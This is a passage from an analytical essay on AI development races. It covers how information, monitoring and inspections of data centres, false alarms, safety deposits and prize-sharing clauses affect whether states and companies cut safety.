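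In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If luck matters a lot, closely matched states gain little from cutting safety, so they are less tempted when they can see each other. Public information then mostly helps, because weak states can see that they are too far behind for a gamble to pay off.

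Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in a race, when nobody knows which methods will work, and high near the end. If so, sharing information would be safest early on, and secrecy would be safest near the end. The lead among AI companies changes often, which suggests that their race is not yet very decisive. But nobody can measure decisiveness, so nobody would know when to stop sharing information.

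Two Cold War races illustrate the difference. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented this race. In the satellite race, by contrast, President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave speed a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases show that information can change how fast states move, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes states cut safety.

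Governments cannot create the setting that is safest in both models, because a developer that knew nothing about its rivals would still know something about its own systems. Secrecy can therefore produce only the setting with private information. It also allows mistakes like the one about Soviet missiles, and Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make agreements harder to reach.

Neither model includes an agreement to slow down, under which monitoring can reduce the lead a company gains by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh show this for companies that try to keep pace with safety research. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed and a rival needs six months to notice that a company has broken away, that company gains a lead worth three months of progress at top speed. If an embedded evaluator reports it within a month, the lead is worth at most half a month. Companies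 can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy anything.

Whether monitoring makes a race more dangerous depends on what the evaluators report. Evidence that a company is keeping its promise reassures its rivals, but evidence of its capabilities may alarm them. A competitor that read METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed could reasonably conclude that it had to hurry. An evaluator that reported only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit would give rivals less reason to hurry.

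### Whether the sight of a leader sets off a sprint

Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race between states while AGI is far off and to destabilise it when AGI is close. A leader that can see its rival is far from being able to deploy no longer fears coming second, so it can wait until deployment is worth the danger to itself. In the earlier example, where deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8 and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, this raises the value at which the leader deploys from 12.5 to 37.5. But Tan warns that a laggard that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own in self-defence.

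A breakout requires the laggard to have a system it can deploy. In Tan's model, both sides can deploy at any moment, and their systems are equally valuable. In practice, a laggard a year behind may have no system that could win the race. It could still try to steal the leader's model or, if it is a state, sabotage the project. A breakout is therefore a danger mainly when the laggard is close behind and has a system that works but is less safe.

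Suppose the laggard's system has a 0.5 chance of being safe, while the leader's has a 0.8 chance. If the laggard waits, it gets no prize and can expect to lose 20 from a catastrophe caused by the leader. If it deploys first, it can expect half of the system's value, minus 50 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the cost of deployment. Rushing is better only if the system is worth more than 80. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the system would have to be worth more than 620. A larger loss gives this laggard more reason to wait, because rushing makes a catastrophe more likely.

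Hostility can remove that restraint. Suppose the leader's success would lower the laggard's payoff by another 50, perhaps because the laggard would lose its independence. Its expected payoff from waiting is then −60. Deploying an almost worthless system also yields about −60, so the laggard prefers deploying any system with a positive value to waiting.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion about states. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard is most likely to cut corners when it is both capable and highly hostile. The United States and China could fit either description, depending on how each government thinks the other would use a decisive advantage.

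Some experimental evidence also suggests that laggards take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to its opponent's behaviour. However, the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, the player who took a risk bore the danger, and the experiment did not test monitoring. The findings support the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking, but not the idea that inspections would set off a sprint.

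Tan's argument doesn't imply that states would be safer without monitoring. In his model, without monitoring, each side fears that the other may deploy at any time, so the race is dangerous throughout. Monitoring makes the early part safer and leaves the end roughly as it was. It makes the end worse only if the laggard would otherwise have stayed calm, as Eisenhower did before Sputnik, because it didn't know how close the leader was. Governments can't count on the laggard remaining unaware, because a spy or a public demonstration could reveal the leader's position, perhaps when there is no time left to negotiate.

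An agreement can reduce this danger by setting its limit well below the threshold. Each side would then learn of a violation while the other was still far from deploying anything decisive, and could restart its own programme in response. If the agreement let both sides advance to one step from the threshold, even honest reports could start a rush.

### Why inspections can threaten the inspected

The states that monitoring is supposed to reassure may also refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the rarity of arms control to a conflict between transparency and security. In the paper's model, one state can secretly arm and another tries to detect it. If detection is likely enough, the first state has no reason to cheat. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, the inspecting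 state may prefer attacking to keeping the agreement.

An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of monitoring to deter cheating and a maximum level to protect the inspected state. Suppose deterrence requires at least a 60% chance of catching a violation, but monitoring that gives more than a 40% chance would reveal enough about the country's defences to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of monitoring would meet both requirements. If better inspection methods raised the safe maximum to 70%, any level between 60% and 70% would meet both.

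Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between openness and security, the two states can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. The inspected state could open itself up until its rival was almost certain to notice a violation, and be no less secure. Coe and Vaynman also find, in an online appendix, that their main results hold when both states can arm.

They test the argument on three sets of negotiations:

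- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had in stock.
- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The same office was also in charge of hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.
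- In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided that it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much.

This can end in war, as it may have in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, according to the American investigation after the war, but senior American officials took its resistance to inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if Iraq could have safely accepted full inspections. That is hard to prove, because American leaders also had other reasons to want Saddam removed.

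### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, large AI data centres are like battleships in that a country can count them mostly from outside. Their use is more like aircraft production in the 1930s, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Inspectors need close access to tell the difference, and closer access also lets them learn more about the facility.

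Inspectors could learn about a better training method, which would help their country catch up. In Gan's simple formula, a follower that starts six months behind needs about 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. If leaks from inspections let it copy the leader 50% faster, it needs less than 10 months. Deterring the follower would then take about a quarter more monitoring, which could cause more leaks. Gan's estimate of the cost of monitoring includes only the resources used, not this loss of security.

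Inspectors could also learn where to strike. In the earlier example of sabotage, an attack had a 50% chance of working, the leader had a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, and a rival that expected to lose 10 from attacking held back. If the rival learned from inspections how to raise the chance of success to 80%, it would attack unless the inspections also convinced it that the leader's chance of crossing the threshold was below about 28%. Inspections that reveal a country's weak points can therefore still make it safer if they prove its restraint, but they make it less safe if they leave the rival in doubt about that restraint.

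*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help governments monitor an agreement, but can also make them better at spying. For example, an AI system that searched a data centre's records for forbidden training runs might also find the centre owner's best research ideas.

Engineers can reduce the problem by building checks that reveal one fact and nothing else. The INF Treaty, for example, allowed intrusive inspections but limited continuous monitoring to one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. A similar check on a data centre might report only that no training run had exceeded the limit. This would protect the developer's algorithms. It would also avoid much of the problem described in *Racing to the Precipice*, because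 the rival would learn that the developer had complied but not exactly how capable its models were.

Such a check couldn't hide the data centre's location, and it would work only on chips that inspectors knew about. To look for hidden chips, inspectors might have to enter military bases and intelligence agencies, where even walking down a corridor could reveal secrets. Iraq mainly feared this kind of exposure, because it could have helped someone plan a coup against Saddam. A sensor that hid the design of Iraq's weapons would not have removed that risk.

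As with secure chips, each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a country is complying. But each country may suspect the third party of helping the other.

The problem is easier for companies under the same government. A regulator or evaluator can keep one company's secrets from another, and a court can punish a leak. Competitors also cannot legally use an inspection report to bomb a data centre. But even a small leak can be damaging when companies are only weeks apart in development, which helps explain why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators.

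### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model and Gan's game, inspectors never accuse an honest party. In practice they sometimes will, for example when a faulty power meter makes ordinary customer traffic look like a training run. If cheating is rare, most alarms can be false even when the test is fairly accurate.

Suppose 1,000 data-centre operators have agreed to a limit and 2% of them cheat. A test catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest operators. These numbers are invented for illustration.

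| | Number | Flagged by the test | Flagged again by an independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Honest operators | 980 | 49 | 2.45 |
| Share of alarms that are right | – | 27% | 87% |

The test flags 67 operators, and 18 of them have cheated, so about 27% of alarms are correct. If inspectors then give those 67 a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, about 19 fail again, and 87% of those have cheated. But requiring two failures means the inspectors miss 19% of cheats instead of 10%.

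The second test has to be independent. If it uses the same power meter, the fault that caused a false alarm will probably cause another. If half of the honest operators that fail the first test also fail the second, an operator that has failed twice is only about 40% likely to have cheated. Inspectors would do better to follow up a suspicious power reading with a different kind of check, such as network records or staff interviews.

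An agreement between the United States and China has only two main parties, so neither government can estimate the chance of cheating by counting how many states cheat. Each has to start from its own estimate of how likely the other is to cheat. A government that puts this at 2% should think a single alarm is probably false, while one that puts it at 20% would be 82% sure of cheating after the same alarm. Two governments can therefore honestly disagree about what the same evidence means, and the more suspicious one will be quicker to respond.

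Repeated tests make at least one false alarm more likely. A state that always complies but faces a 5% chance of a false alarm each month has a 46% chance of at least one within a year and a 71% chance within two. If inspectors accuse a state only after a second, independent test confirms the first, the chance of a false accusation within two years is about 6%.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. With the payoffs in Gan's game, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a secret advance. If an honest state also had a 46% chance of setting off a race through a false alarm, the chance of detection would have to be about 63%. A more sensitive test can therefore be a weaker deterrent if it produces many more false alarms.

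How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If a mistaken response would do as much harm as leaving a real violation unanswered, the government should respond only if it is more than 50% sure. In the example, that means it shouldn't act on the first alarm but can act on the second. If a mistaken response would do only a tenth as much harm, as holding up a shipment of chips for a month might, the government needs to be only about 9% sure. After one alarm, it could therefore delay chip shipments and prepare to restart its own programme, but wait for a second, independent check before restarting or resorting to sabotage.

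The second check takes time, which leaves less time to respond effectively. A month's delay may be acceptable when the response window is close to a year, but it is too long for two companies a week apart, which would need evaluators who can investigate an alarm within days.

### Raising the cost of deployment or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two measures that, unlike these precautions, would change the value of coming first. One would make unsafe deployment more expensive, and the other would reduce what a developer loses by coming second.

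The first is a deposit that a developer would make before deploying AGI, either by handing a large sum to an independent custodian or by tying it up in a catastrophe bond, a security whose owner loses money if a specified event occurs. The developer would get its money back if the system proved safe. The shared catastrophe cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, but the loss of the deposit doesn't, because only the developer that deploys can lose it.

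The second is a windfall clause, which would give part of the winner's gains to others. The table uses the same numbers as before, so deployment benefits the two sides combined only if the system is worth more than 62.5.

| Arrangement | Value at which a developer deploys |
|---|---|
| No deposit and no sharing | 12.5 |
| Follower gets 20% | 20.8 |
| Follower gets 40% | 62.5 |
| Deposit of 50 | 25 |
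| Deposit of 100 | 37.5 |
| Deposit of 200 | 62.5 |
| Follower gets 20%, deposit of 100 | 62.5 |

A deposit of 100 removes the suicide region, in which a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan asks for 200, twice the loss to one side, because the developer should also take its rival's loss into account. Combining deposits with sharing makes each easier to achieve, since a developer that shares 20% needs to deposit only half as much.

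Tan's description of the deposit doesn't quite match his formula. He writes that a developer would forfeit the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his formula, the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in this example. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a deposit of 200 under the formula.

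Tan acknowledges that a deposit of twice the damage from a global catastrophe is impossible. A smaller deposit tied to certification is more practical, but somebody has to decide which systems to certify, and there is no agreed test for alignment. Tan also notes that forfeiting the deposit could be rational for a developer that believed its system would bring total dominance. The developer might even expect to be powerful enough afterwards to take the money back.

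Sharing the prize works better than a deposit when the danger is very large. If each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the deposit has to rise to 2,000, while the follower's share has to rise only from 40% to about 49%. The share never has to reach 50%, because with an equal split neither side gains by being the one to deploy.

A payment to the rival slows the race more than a payment of the same size to the public, because it makes second place more attractive as well as making first place less attractive. A clause that paid the public would have to take 80% of the winner's gains to raise the threshold to 62.5. The windfall clause that Tan cites, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is meant to spread the benefits of AI for the common good. That may be a better use of the money, but it does less to slow the race unless the losing developers are among those who benefit.

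Sharing the gains also becomes harder with more competitors. If five companies compete and all would suffer from a catastrophe, the value at which deployment benefits them as a group rises to 137.5. The winner would have to give each of its four rivals about 18% of its gains and keep only 27%.

### Whether a winner would keep its promise to share

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem from the follower's side by promising to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. Its charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival's success in the next two years. Monitoring could make such a promise more useful, because news of a rival's progress would prompt the follower to help instead of sprint.

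The follower may gain from helping the leader even if it gets no share of the prize. In Tan's example, if the follower's help raises the leader's chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.9, the follower's expected loss from a catastrophe falls from 20 to 10. But the follower also gives up its chance of winning, so it has to believe that the leader is better placed to finish safely and would not abuse its victory. A company that considers itself the most careful one, or a state that fears domination, will find this hard to believe.

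A share of the prize would give the follower a better reason to help, provided the winner paid it. Suppose an agreement promises the follower 40%, but each side thinks the winner is only 50% likely to pay. The promise is then worth about as much as a guaranteed 20%, and the value at which developers deploy rises only to 20.8, instead of the 62.5 it would reach if payment were certain.

Courts can enforce such a promise between companies, and a follower that already owns part of the winner, as Google owns part of Anthropic, doesn't need the winner's goodwill. But the winner's managers might still move the most valuable technology to a company that the follower has no stake in.

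*The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats, and the laggard can resume its programme if the leader stops sharing. It does not depend on a promise about the distant future, such as a promise to share a decisive advantage, which no court could enforce against a state.

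The United States could, for example, give China access to medical discoveries made with AI for as long as China kept to a limit on training. China would then benefit during the race instead of depending on the winner's generosity afterwards. But each side can punish the other only while the laggard could still resume its programme in time to catch up. If the leader crossed the threshold and gained a decisive advantage, it could stop sharing without fear of punishment, so the pact would also have to keep the leader below the threshold.
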